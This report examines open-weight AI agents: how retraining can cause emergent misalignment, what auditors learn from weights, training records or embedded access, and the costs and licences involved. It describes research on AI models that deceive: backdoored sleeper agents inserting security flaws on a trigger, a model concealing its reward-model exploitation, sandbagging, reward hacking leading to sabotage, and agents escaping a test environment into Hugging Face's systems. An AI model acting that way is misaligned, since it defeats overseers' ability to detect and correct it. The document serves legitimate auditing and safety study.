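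Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible LoRA adapter. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and larger models were more susceptible. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping earlier often avoided it. This is encouraging for outsiders, but the agents they most want to retrain are large and so may be more susceptible.

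Reversing the damage may also be harder than early reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. It reproduced the original effect, but both misalignment and realignment depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Most of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared after controlling for response length.

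Most of this evidence comes from models that answer questions rather than agents working on long tasks. Flawed training environments are the most likely cause of a similar problem in agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found sabotage in models that had learned to hack coding rewards. An outsider who trains an agent with a verifier that can be gamed could therefore make it behave worse without including any examples of bad behaviour.

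### Which habits will return?

An outsider who lacks the original rewards can often find out what an agent does, but not why. Even comparing the agent with its base checkpoint, when one is available, does not show whether a habit came from SFT examples, a deliberate reward or an accident of RL.

The most troublesome habits may be those the developer suppressed. If another company received Composer 2's weights and continued RL with a reward only for passing tests, it would see a model that writes tidy comments and uses a range of tools, with no sign that Cursor had to train it to do either. If long comments helped the model solve problems, they could return, because the new reward would not discourage them. When Xiaomi trained agents without a grader model, which created the same pressure, their code got worse.

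Outsiders can partly make up for this by running their own tests before, during and after training. A useful set would include impossible tasks, harmful requests, misleading tool output and actions that call for permission. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* adds the check of fine-tuning a second copy on matched harmless data, to separate the effect of the new material from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Refusals can vary by 26 points between random seeds, so a single run is weak evidence.

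Some changes may also become predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test prompts, recorded before any narrow fine-tuning, could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. The method needs the weights but not the developer's rewards, so outsiders could use it. However, it depends on choosing the right prompts, and an outsider who has never seen a suppressed habit may not think to test for it. Finding deliberately hidden behaviour is even harder and is a job for auditors.

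## What can auditors learn from weights alone?

An auditor of an agent usually asks four questions: what it can do, what it tends to do, why it does it, and whether training on similar tasks has inflated its test scores. How well the auditor can answer them depends on access. An API lets the auditor send prompts to a model on someone else's machines, while the weights let the auditor run the model directly. The training record adds material that most developers keep private, including tasks, graders, rollouts and intermediate checkpoints. Staff-like access means working inside the company with its employees and unreleased models.

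| Access | What can it do? | What does it tend to do? | Why? | Are its scores inflated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | A lower limit, which refusals may depress | Its behaviour on the prompts tried, in the version then on offer | Guesses | Hints, such as worse scores on new tasks |
| Weights | A firmer lower limit, after fine-tuning | The same, with repeatable tests and a view of internal activity | Which internal activity drives a behaviour | Better hints, such as the exact probability of a test's text |
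| Weights and training record | As with weights | Also how often it did something in training | Retraining without a suspect task can test a cause | A search can find test tasks and near copies |
| Staff-like access | Whatever the developer lets the auditor test | Also its conduct in internal use | Records, interviews and perhaps experiments | A search, if the developer permits it |

The first column contains only lower limits on a model's abilities, because a model may fail a test of an ability it has if the prompt or harness is poor.

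API access varies widely. For its June test of the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons). In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 can read its reasoning and publish the results without asking Moonshot.

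### What a downloaded copy adds

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists this stability as a benefit of open weights, along with safety research that requires access to them. An auditor can repeat a test a year later and know that any difference in the results comes from the test or the software around the model.

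Agent tests are expensive and often small, so repetition matters. K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. By the usual statistical method, that result is consistent with a true success rate between about 0.3% and 45%. Ten successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to between 5% and 18%. AISI estimates that one long attempt on the same network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, another open-weight agent, so a hundred would cost about $4,600.

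Auditors can also fine-tune the weights to look for abilities that a model hides by deliberately underperforming on tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those models. Prompting did not reliably restore the missing performance, but fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration did in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score after fine-tuning shows that the model can reach that score with a little training, but doesn't prove that it had been sandbagging.

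### The sleeper-agent result

Inspecting a model's internal activity is most useful when ordinary tests would find nothing. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. An auditor whose prompts never mentioned 2024 would have missed this behaviour.

SFT, RL and adversarial training all failed to remove the hidden behaviour reliably. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. This could even make the models better at recognising the true trigger, and so harder to catch. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately, so we can infer little from the result about how often such behaviour arises by itself, but it does show that a model can pass many tests without being safe.

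Later in 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues found a way to catch these models from the inside, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*. The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers *h*, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".
2. Subtract the average activity for "no" from the average for "yes". The result, *v*, is a direction in the space of possible activity.
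3. On a new prompt, compute the score *s* = *h* · *v*, which is high when the activity points in that direction.

The probe's score ranked a prompt that triggered the bad behaviour above a harmless one more than 99% of the time, even though the probe was built without information about the trigger. An auditor can't do this through an ordinary API, which returns only text. The probe may have worked so well because deliberately planting a behaviour leaves an unusually clear mark in the model. A behaviour learned from a flawed reward could be harder to detect.

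### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors with different kinds of access to a model could find its hidden objective. They first trained an Anthropic model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

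Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not find it.

Some of the winning teams used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. Some had the model write the user's side of a conversation, because it had learned to withhold information only in the role of the assistant. The teams also searched the training data, where the invented documents explicitly described the errors.

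No team in the game had the weights without the data, so the game can't show how much the weights contributed, though people often cite it as evidence for giving them to auditors. With only four teams, differences in skill could also explain part of the outcome. And few real developers would leave a written description of an agent's fault in its training data.

Later work has made such games larger and more automated. In 2025, Anthropic gave the same model to an AI investigator, which found the root cause in 13% of single investigations, and 42% of the time when it pooled findings from many investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, supplies 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Their automated investigator did best with tools that only send prompts, although tools for inspecting internal activity sometimes helped. It found behaviours more easily when the models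 had learned them from invented documents, as in the original game, than from demonstrations.

These results weaken the case for using weights to find hidden behaviour, at least with current inspection methods. A patient auditor may find much of that behaviour with good prompts alone. Weights are more useful for checking a suspicion, because the auditor can fine-tune the model, probe it and run the same test thousands of times.

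### What the weights leave out

The weights do not show whether a habit came from a reward, from SFT examples or from an accident of training. This matters to an auditor because habits with different causes could look the same on today's tests but lead to different behaviour on an unusual task.

The weights also do not come with a list of the exploits that the developer found and patched. For example, an auditor who knows that Xiaomi stopped its agents from downloading later software releases can allow those downloads again in a test and see whether the agent makes them. Without the list, auditors have to think of the exploit themselves.

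The training record is also much larger than any audit. If an agent does something alarming in one rollout out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At Tinker's prices for Kimi K3.1 Pro, that many 50-turn rollouts would cost around $60,000. The published part of Xiaomi's main run contained about 750,000 rollouts, so the same behaviour would have occurred about 75 times, in logs that a developer can search if it has kept them.

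The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR considers necessary to explain why an agent misbehaved. Investigators should be able to run the models, either read complete transcripts or reconstruct the environments, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also run ablations, in which they remove part of the training data, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour disappears. Someone with only the weights can run the models but can't do the rest.

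### Are the test scores inflated?

Contamination means that a test's tasks, or something close to them, were in the training data. Outsiders can detect the crudest kind. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem in a public mathematics test and checked whether they could complete the wording. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, but for none of the problems in a set published after the model's release.

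Agents raise a subtler problem. Practice on thousands of GitHub repairs improves an agent at repairing software, but it also teaches the habits of one kind of test, such as where the bug usually lies and how long a patch should be. No text needs to repeat for the score to rise. An auditor can estimate the effect by comparing the agent with a reference model on a public test and on fresh tasks of the same kind:

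inflation = (P_agent − F_agent) − (P_ref − F_ref)

Here *P* is the score on the public test and *F* the score on the fresh tasks. If the agent scores 80 and 60, and the reference model 70 and 62, the estimate is 20 − 8 = 12 points. Subtracting the reference model's drop allows for the possibility that the fresh tasks are harder.

This method works through an API, but it requires a reference model that has not trained on anything like the test. Only a published training record can establish that, so open pipelines such as Olmo 3 are useful for auditing other developers' models. Few agents qualify, because most of those with open training data are weak at long tasks. Fresh tasks also become unsuitable once developers have seen them.

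### Whose outputs did the model learn from?

Auditors can't tell from weights alone whether a model was distilled from another. A model that sounds like Claude or calls itself ChatGPT may have trained on that model's rollouts, or it may have picked up the same phrases from the many AI-written pages on the web. Xiaomi says its 9B model learned from MiMo's rollouts, but other cases are only suspected. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, for example, raises distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on software exploits.

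It matters which model wrote the training data, even if the text looks harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues had a model that preferred owls generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed a stronger preference for owls, though the lists never mentioned them. The effect appeared when the two models came from the same starting model. An auditor who reads every SFT rollout could therefore miss an inherited trait, and would do better to find out which model wrote the rollouts and audit that model too.

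### Tracing a behaviour to its cause

A published pipeline should make it possible to trace a habit back to the reward or task that taught it. For agents, there is no clear public case of an outsider doing this with someone else's pipeline. Among the nearest examples, researchers added information to Olmo's training data, but they were studying knowledge rather than an agent's habits. Zarov and colleagues found leaked solutions in Xiaomi's released tasks, but did not show that Xiaomi's models had learned to cheat from them. Raoof and colleagues traced an agent's shorter searches to the contest problems it had practised on, but they used their own pipeline.

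Outsiders have had a closer view of training inside a closed company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier work with OpenAI, in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Someone with only the finished checkpoint could have observed the preference, but not its growth during training.

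The gap exists partly because open agent pipelines are new and few, and partly because ablations are expensive. A fair ablation compares several runs with the suspect tasks against several without them, because results differ between random seeds. Six modest runs on a nine-billion-parameter model would cost about $26,000 on Tinker, while six runs the size of Xiaomi's RL for its Pro model would cost nearly $16 million. Outsiders can therefore trace causes in small agents and hope that the findings hold for large ones.

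### Government tests of open-weight agents

The most thorough public tests of open-weight agents come from two government bodies, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, and mostly measure what an agent can do. Their joint test of K3 used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps behind K3.

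The two institutes published these results on 23 July, before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They say K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of tests. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. So the best-known government test of an open-weight agent had few of the advantages that open weights offer.

AISI's separate, broader study of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro used 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, as well as simulated networks. The two agents did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not optimise its set-up for them. It also could not tell from the record of an attack whether an agent stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long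 task.

CAISI has tested several open-weight models from China. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but less capable than the leading American ones. In its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI said the agent may be harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but that anyone running the model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

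Government bodies have interests too. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, announced its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek with a statement from the Secretary of Commerce that American AI "dominates". That doesn't make the measurements wrong, and open weights let others check them. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from setbacks much better than GLM-5.2, but solved none of the challenges in the harder of two sets. These results agree well with the governments' assessment that K3 is a capable agent some way behind the best.

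### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Closed developers have meanwhile begun to give auditors internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It has instead given METR access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the arrangement covers six METR staff, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

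Earlier terms were much narrower. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

In its first large study under closer access, METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at around twice their earlier rate.

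METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR could disclose the redactions and say which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Inside access also did not settle whether scores were inflated. The estimated speed-up on one index fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models. METR offers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models or that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

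OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.
- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. One of its questions is whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' control.
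- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam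 Altman, had promised.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no set standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled system for funding them.

### Which kind of agent do outsiders know better?

The public is better able to judge what an agent can do when its weights are open. Any competent group can test K3 and publish the result, and a rival can repeat the test. Readers of an embedded assessment, by contrast, have to trust a few people whom the company admitted and whose evidence it may redact.

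Embedded assessors have a better chance of explaining an agent's conduct than auditors who have only the weights. OpenAI has agreed to show METR rollouts and checkpoints, the kind of record that Moonshot has not released for K3. These records also reveal events that a finished model cannot. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The same argument applies to released weights, which are usually a final checkpoint.

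But a company can withdraw access to a closed model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model chiefly responsible for the break-in, so when METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, investigated, they could read its transcripts but not run it. Anyone who had kept a copy of an open-weight agent could have tried to reproduce the behaviour.

For now, outsiders can verify more about K3 than about Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents, though a few assessors probably know more about why those companies' agents act as they do. How much of what these assessors know becomes public depends on reports that OpenAI's assessors have not yet published.

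Developers could both release weights and give auditors internal access. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having "no company involvement", while its tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were mostly partnerships. gpt-oss came closest to combining the two, since METR reviewed OpenAI's risk experiments before the company released the weights. A developer such as Moonshot could go further, with little risk to its trade secrets, by letting a few auditors search its rollouts and graders while everyone else tests the model.

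## Do open weights spread capability or leave it concentrated?

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but what they can do with it depends on their chips, money and staff. Many organisations can run a frontier-scale open agent, fewer can retrain one, and fewer still can pretrain a comparable model. Open weights could therefore spread the ability to use strong agents while a handful of companies keep the ability to make them.

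### What it costs to run, retrain or originate K3

K3's files take up 1.56 TB. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a post from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, says the model barely fits on one machine with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 of the older B200s. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. To serve many customers, Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips, according to GMI Cloud, another chip-rental company.

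Most users can avoid this expense by paying per token. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens. Counting output alone, a cluster that costs $64 an hour would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens a second to match that price. On 16 newer chips, vLLM reached 370 tokens a second for a single user. Running K3 privately therefore makes sense mainly for firms that run many agents at once or have data that must stay on their own machines.

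Retraining can start cheaply. The 12-hour LoRA run on K3 that LMSYS described would cost about $15,000 at Fireworks' rates, and a modest agentic run of 100 steps on the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $92,000 on Tinker. Improving an agent across several fields costs millions of dollars. Xiaomi's run cost $2.6 million, and that was with a smaller model. Creating the training tasks costs extra. Yu and colleagues made simple office tasks for $4.36 each. At that price, the roughly 47,000 prompts in Xiaomi's run would cost about $200,000, and harder tasks would cost more.

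Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives neither the cost of training K3 nor the amount of text used, so any estimate for originating such a model rests on assumptions. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

K3 has 104 billion active parameters. This estimate assumes it was trained on 30 trillion tokens, the amount Xiaomi used for its Pro model, though K3 may have used more or fewer. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might sustain 40% of that, so the training run would take about 13 million chip-hours. That would cost $26 million at Hyperstack's $2 per chip-hour, or $104 million at the $8 Fireworks charges for the similar H200.

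| | Running K3 | Retraining K3 | Originating a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 8 B300s at least, 64 or more for a large service | 64 GB300s for a LoRA adapter | 10,000 H100s for about 54 days |
| Computing cost | From $64 an hour | $15,000 for a small test, $92,000 for a modest agentic run, millions for a broad one | $26 million to $104 million for one pretraining run |
| Tasks and data | None | From about $200,000 for 47,000 simple tasks | No figure on the model card |

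The last column covers one successful pretraining run. A developer also pays for failed experiments, smaller trial models, data and post-training. Salaries are the least certain part of all three columns, because developers who describe their runs give the cost of chips but seldom the cost of staff. A well-funded start-up could probably afford one such run, but few could afford the years of work that make it likely to succeed.

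### Margins and investment

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Ai2's Olmo models, argues in *Kimi K3*, an essay from July 2026, that strong open models weaken the finances of closed laboratories. The argument goes as follows:

1. When customers can get similar ability from an open model, closed laboratories cannot charge as much for theirs.
2. Their profits fall, so they have less to spend on the next model. Investors also expect less from them, which makes it harder to raise money.
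3. Progress at the frontier slows somewhat. Meanwhile, cheaper models reach more businesses, and nearly every business could eventually build agents for its own field.

Lambert welcomes this because it gives society more time to adapt and leaves less power with any one company. He doesn't expect it to ruin OpenAI or Anthropic, which he thinks will remain among the most valuable companies.

Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, accepts the mechanism but dislikes the result. In a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced in full, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. He expects a world dominated by such models to end with the state providing AI as a public service. He says that while he was in government, supposed supporters of faster AI progress lobbied him for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of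 dollars, so that start-ups could train models with a subsidy and give them away.

Somebody has to pay for training, and Artzi (2026) raises the same problem from a more sympathetic position in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but they cannot donate the chips and electricity for a pretraining run. Moonshot is a private company, but Artzi points out that outsiders cannot tell how much Chinese laboratories depend on state subsidies. It is therefore hard to say whether K3 shows that a private company can bear the cost, which would count against Ball's prediction.

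Prices give some support to the first step of Lambert's argument. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he thought everyone in the field would welcome. But the pressure from K3 was modest at first. It cost an average of $0.94 per task, according to The Decoder, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. K3 was only about 10% cheaper than Sol, partly because it uses many tokens. A closed laboratory can keep healthy margins if the open alternative is almost as expensive to run. These figures also don't show whether price pressure has led anyone to cut investment.

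Lambert adds that the ability to customise open models may not matter if closed ones get too far ahead. Cognition's work on K3 is one test of this. According to Moonshot's model card, K3 scored 67.5% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%. Cognition's retrained version matched Sol's score in September, so at most two months of specialisation had brought an open model level with July's best closed model on that test. But the closed laboratories had released new models by then, and these scored about twice as high as Cognition's on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.

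Specialisation is thus worth roughly one generation of closed models on some coding tasks and much less on others. Lambert estimated K3's original lag at three to five months, while Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, estimated at least four and probably six. A company that retrains an open model has to make up that lag plus the time its own training takes. It can still do well in a field where closed models improve slowly or where it has private data that those models lack.

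### Amodei on powerful open models

Reports in July that US officials might restrict Chinese models led 77 organisations to sign a letter defending open weights, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Microsoft signed it, but Anthropic did not, and some people accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and said users pay only for the computing needed to run them.

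He warns about models that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Developers can hardly put guardrails on open weights or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them. He argues that banning American businesses from using such models would not help, because legitimate businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse them. He instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with weaker ones exempt. He also wants to keep advanced chips from China and stop large-scale distillation of American models.

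Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a vaccine campaign takes years. That is a reasonable objection to a general rule, but it doesn't show that any current open model is dangerous enough to withhold. Amodei says tests should settle that question.

Amodei addressed concentration more directly in August. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI tends to concentrate power because models improve with the resources spent on them. He said open weights are a little better in this respect but mainly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

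This is largely right about developing models but less so about running them. Eight B300s are expensive, but thousands of organisations could buy or rent them. Even Moonshot doesn't fit his argument well, because it came within months of the frontier with far fewer chips than its American rivals. Moonshot says K3's design and training methods turn compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's did.

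Amodei attributes such results to distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Lambert thinks it contributed little to K3, and Mowshowitz calls the model "somewhat distilled". The disagreement matters for concentration because, if K3 depended heavily on the outputs of closed models, cheap frontier models will exist only as long as somebody else pays for expensive ones. If it did not, more companies could follow Moonshot's example.

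### Academics and hosting companies

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. Published work on agents supports this, but mostly for small models. Academic groups also benefit from larger models without training them, because they can train smaller models on the larger models' rollouts. Few university groups could do their own RL on K3, so a licence that allows it does not help them much.

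Very large open models serve the customers of the few companies with enough chips to run them, as well as the companies themselves. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, explains in the article that open weights let Moonshot use capacity that other companies have already paid for. A customer who cannot afford a single B300 can choose between several hosts, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may sell access to it.

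Outsiders also improve the software that runs the model. After Moonshot released its attention code, an independent programmer, Shikhar Mishra, made it faster on H100s. The vLLM team checked his changes on newer chips within a day and included them in its program. Such contributions require skill and access to a few chips, but not a pretraining budget.

Hosting companies and chip makers have their own reasons to support open weights. Artzi notes that NVIDIA benefits when many developers train and run models and none is large enough to design its own chips. Competition among hosts may lower prices for users while leaving all of them dependent on the same few hardware suppliers.

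### Dependence on the next release

A company that retrains an open model can keep using it whatever the original developer does next. But it cannot make the next base model, and its agent will probably fall behind unless somebody releases a better base model. Composer 2.5, for example, soon trailed Moonshot's own K2.7 on most of Cognition's tests.

Western companies have mostly depended on Chinese developers for these releases. Cursor and Cognition started from Kimi models, Mercor from Qwen and Prime Intellect from GLM. They had few alternatives among the strongest models. Lambert's July ranking named the best model from each of eight leading laboratories, and only those from Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba had open weights, either released or promised.

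Lambert thinks these companies originally released their models to win users, attention and feedback. Ball adds that they are behind, and that few people would pay for second-best models from China. Both explanations imply that a developer might stop releasing models once it has plenty of paying customers. In July, however, Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, promised to release one with 2.4 trillion parameters, and China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly called for open-source AI.

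Releases can also become less useful even if they continue. K2.5 and K3, for example, came without base checkpoints. Outsiders still got a much stronger model each time, and Cognition's results suggest that a stronger finished agent is more useful for adding skill than an older base.

American policy adds to the uncertainty. Lambert quotes an Axios report that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from access to them without a licence. US export controls limit how many Chinese companies can train frontier models, but Chan says the resulting chip shortage also makes releasing the weights more attractive.

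American alternatives exist but have not yet replaced the Chinese models. OpenAI and Google publish open-weight families but keep their most capable models closed. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July, and Lambert considered it strong but not as capable as K3. NVIDIA and Ai2 release their models more openly, but those models are much smaller. Amazon's Ergo is closer in size but was released only in December. Companies that want to start from an American model now have several to choose from, though these are probably less capable than the Chinese ones.

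### What became of Cursor's own model

Cursor's editor relied heavily on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sold rival coding agents. The market research firm IDC (2026) observes that this gave the two suppliers influence over Cursor's costs and release timing. K2.5's open weights let Cursor build a competitive model of its own without first paying for a full pretraining run.

In April 2026, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX and said its training had been "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion for their joint work, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it said it was also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much total compute.

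The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reported in June that Cursor's model had no open-source base, was similar in size to the leading closed models and would be ready within weeks. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it had trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Given the timing, Grok 4.5 was probably the promised model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says SpaceXAI was pitching the model more for coding and other agentic work than as a chatbot.

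SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August. In its announcement, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips, and named Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result of the joint work. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that by 30 November Cursor had become Grok Build, though it kept the harness that had made it popular.

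Open weights helped a company that made an editor become a serious model developer within months. But it gave up its independence and joined SpaceX, a much larger company, to make its own base model. The purchase price is a poor guide to what a base model costs, because SpaceX was also buying a successful product, its customers and its staff.

Starting from scratch did not produce an immediate lead either. Lambert's July ranking put Grok 4.5 one place below K3, which anyone would be able to download by the end of that month. Cognition has so far retrained successive Kimi models instead. That is far cheaper, but it works only while Moonshot keeps releasing models worth retraining.

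### Are tasks or chips harder to get?

Cursor blamed a shortage of compute rather than tasks, but its position was unusual. It could see from its product what developers ask for, and it could generate practice tasks from existing codebases. A company that can do both will tend to run short of compute before it runs short of tasks.

Xiaomi's run used about $55 of computing per prompt ($2.6 million divided by 47,000 prompts). If a suitable task costs less than that to build, computing is the larger expense. Yu and colleagues' figure of $4.36 per task is well below $55, but if only 7% of candidates were usable, as in Du and colleagues' collection, each usable task would cost about $60. These numbers come from different kinds of task, so they show only that computing and task-building could cost similar amounts. Tasks written by lawyers or bankers would cost much more.

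The comparison between task costs and chip costs changes over several runs, because a developer can reuse some of its tasks but has to pay for chips every time. However, stronger agents need harder tasks, which are also harder to write and check.

The leading laboratories spend heavily on both. Lambert mentions "billion dollar budgets" for data at Anthropic and says that China's emerging data industry is far behind. A billion dollars is about ten times the upper estimate for a single K3-sized pretraining run. Lambert gives no breakdown, though, and such a budget presumably pays for more than RL environments. He also recalls shocking Moonshot's researchers by joking that an average researcher at OpenAI might have a few thousand H100s' worth of compute.

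For outsiders who want to retrain an existing agent, good tasks are usually scarcer than compute. They can rent 64 chips by the hour, but they can't rent a large, well-checked collection of hard tasks across many fields. Vendors sell parts of such a collection, and a company with its own software and records can build tasks for its own work. For developers trying to build a new frontier model, compute still appears to be the main constraint. Moonshot could build its own tasks for K3, but it did not have enough chips to serve the customers who wanted the finished model.

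## What do licences and laws require developers to disclose?

A licence sets out what people may do with the material a developer has released, but it rarely obliges the developer to release more. A law can, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers to disclose some facts about training, mostly to regulators. However, the Act has no rule specifically for the tasks, graders and RL code that outsiders need most.

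### The Kimi K3 License

Moonshot wrote its own licence for K3. The text, *Kimi K3*, is based on the MIT licence and adds conditions for large companies. The table compares it with MIT and Apache 2.0, the standard licences Moonshot used for its infrastructure code.

| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | Kimi K3 License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and selling the result | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with conditions for large companies |
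| Hosting the model for customers | Allowed | Allowed | Larger companies need a separate agreement |
| Distillation | No limit | No limit | No limit |
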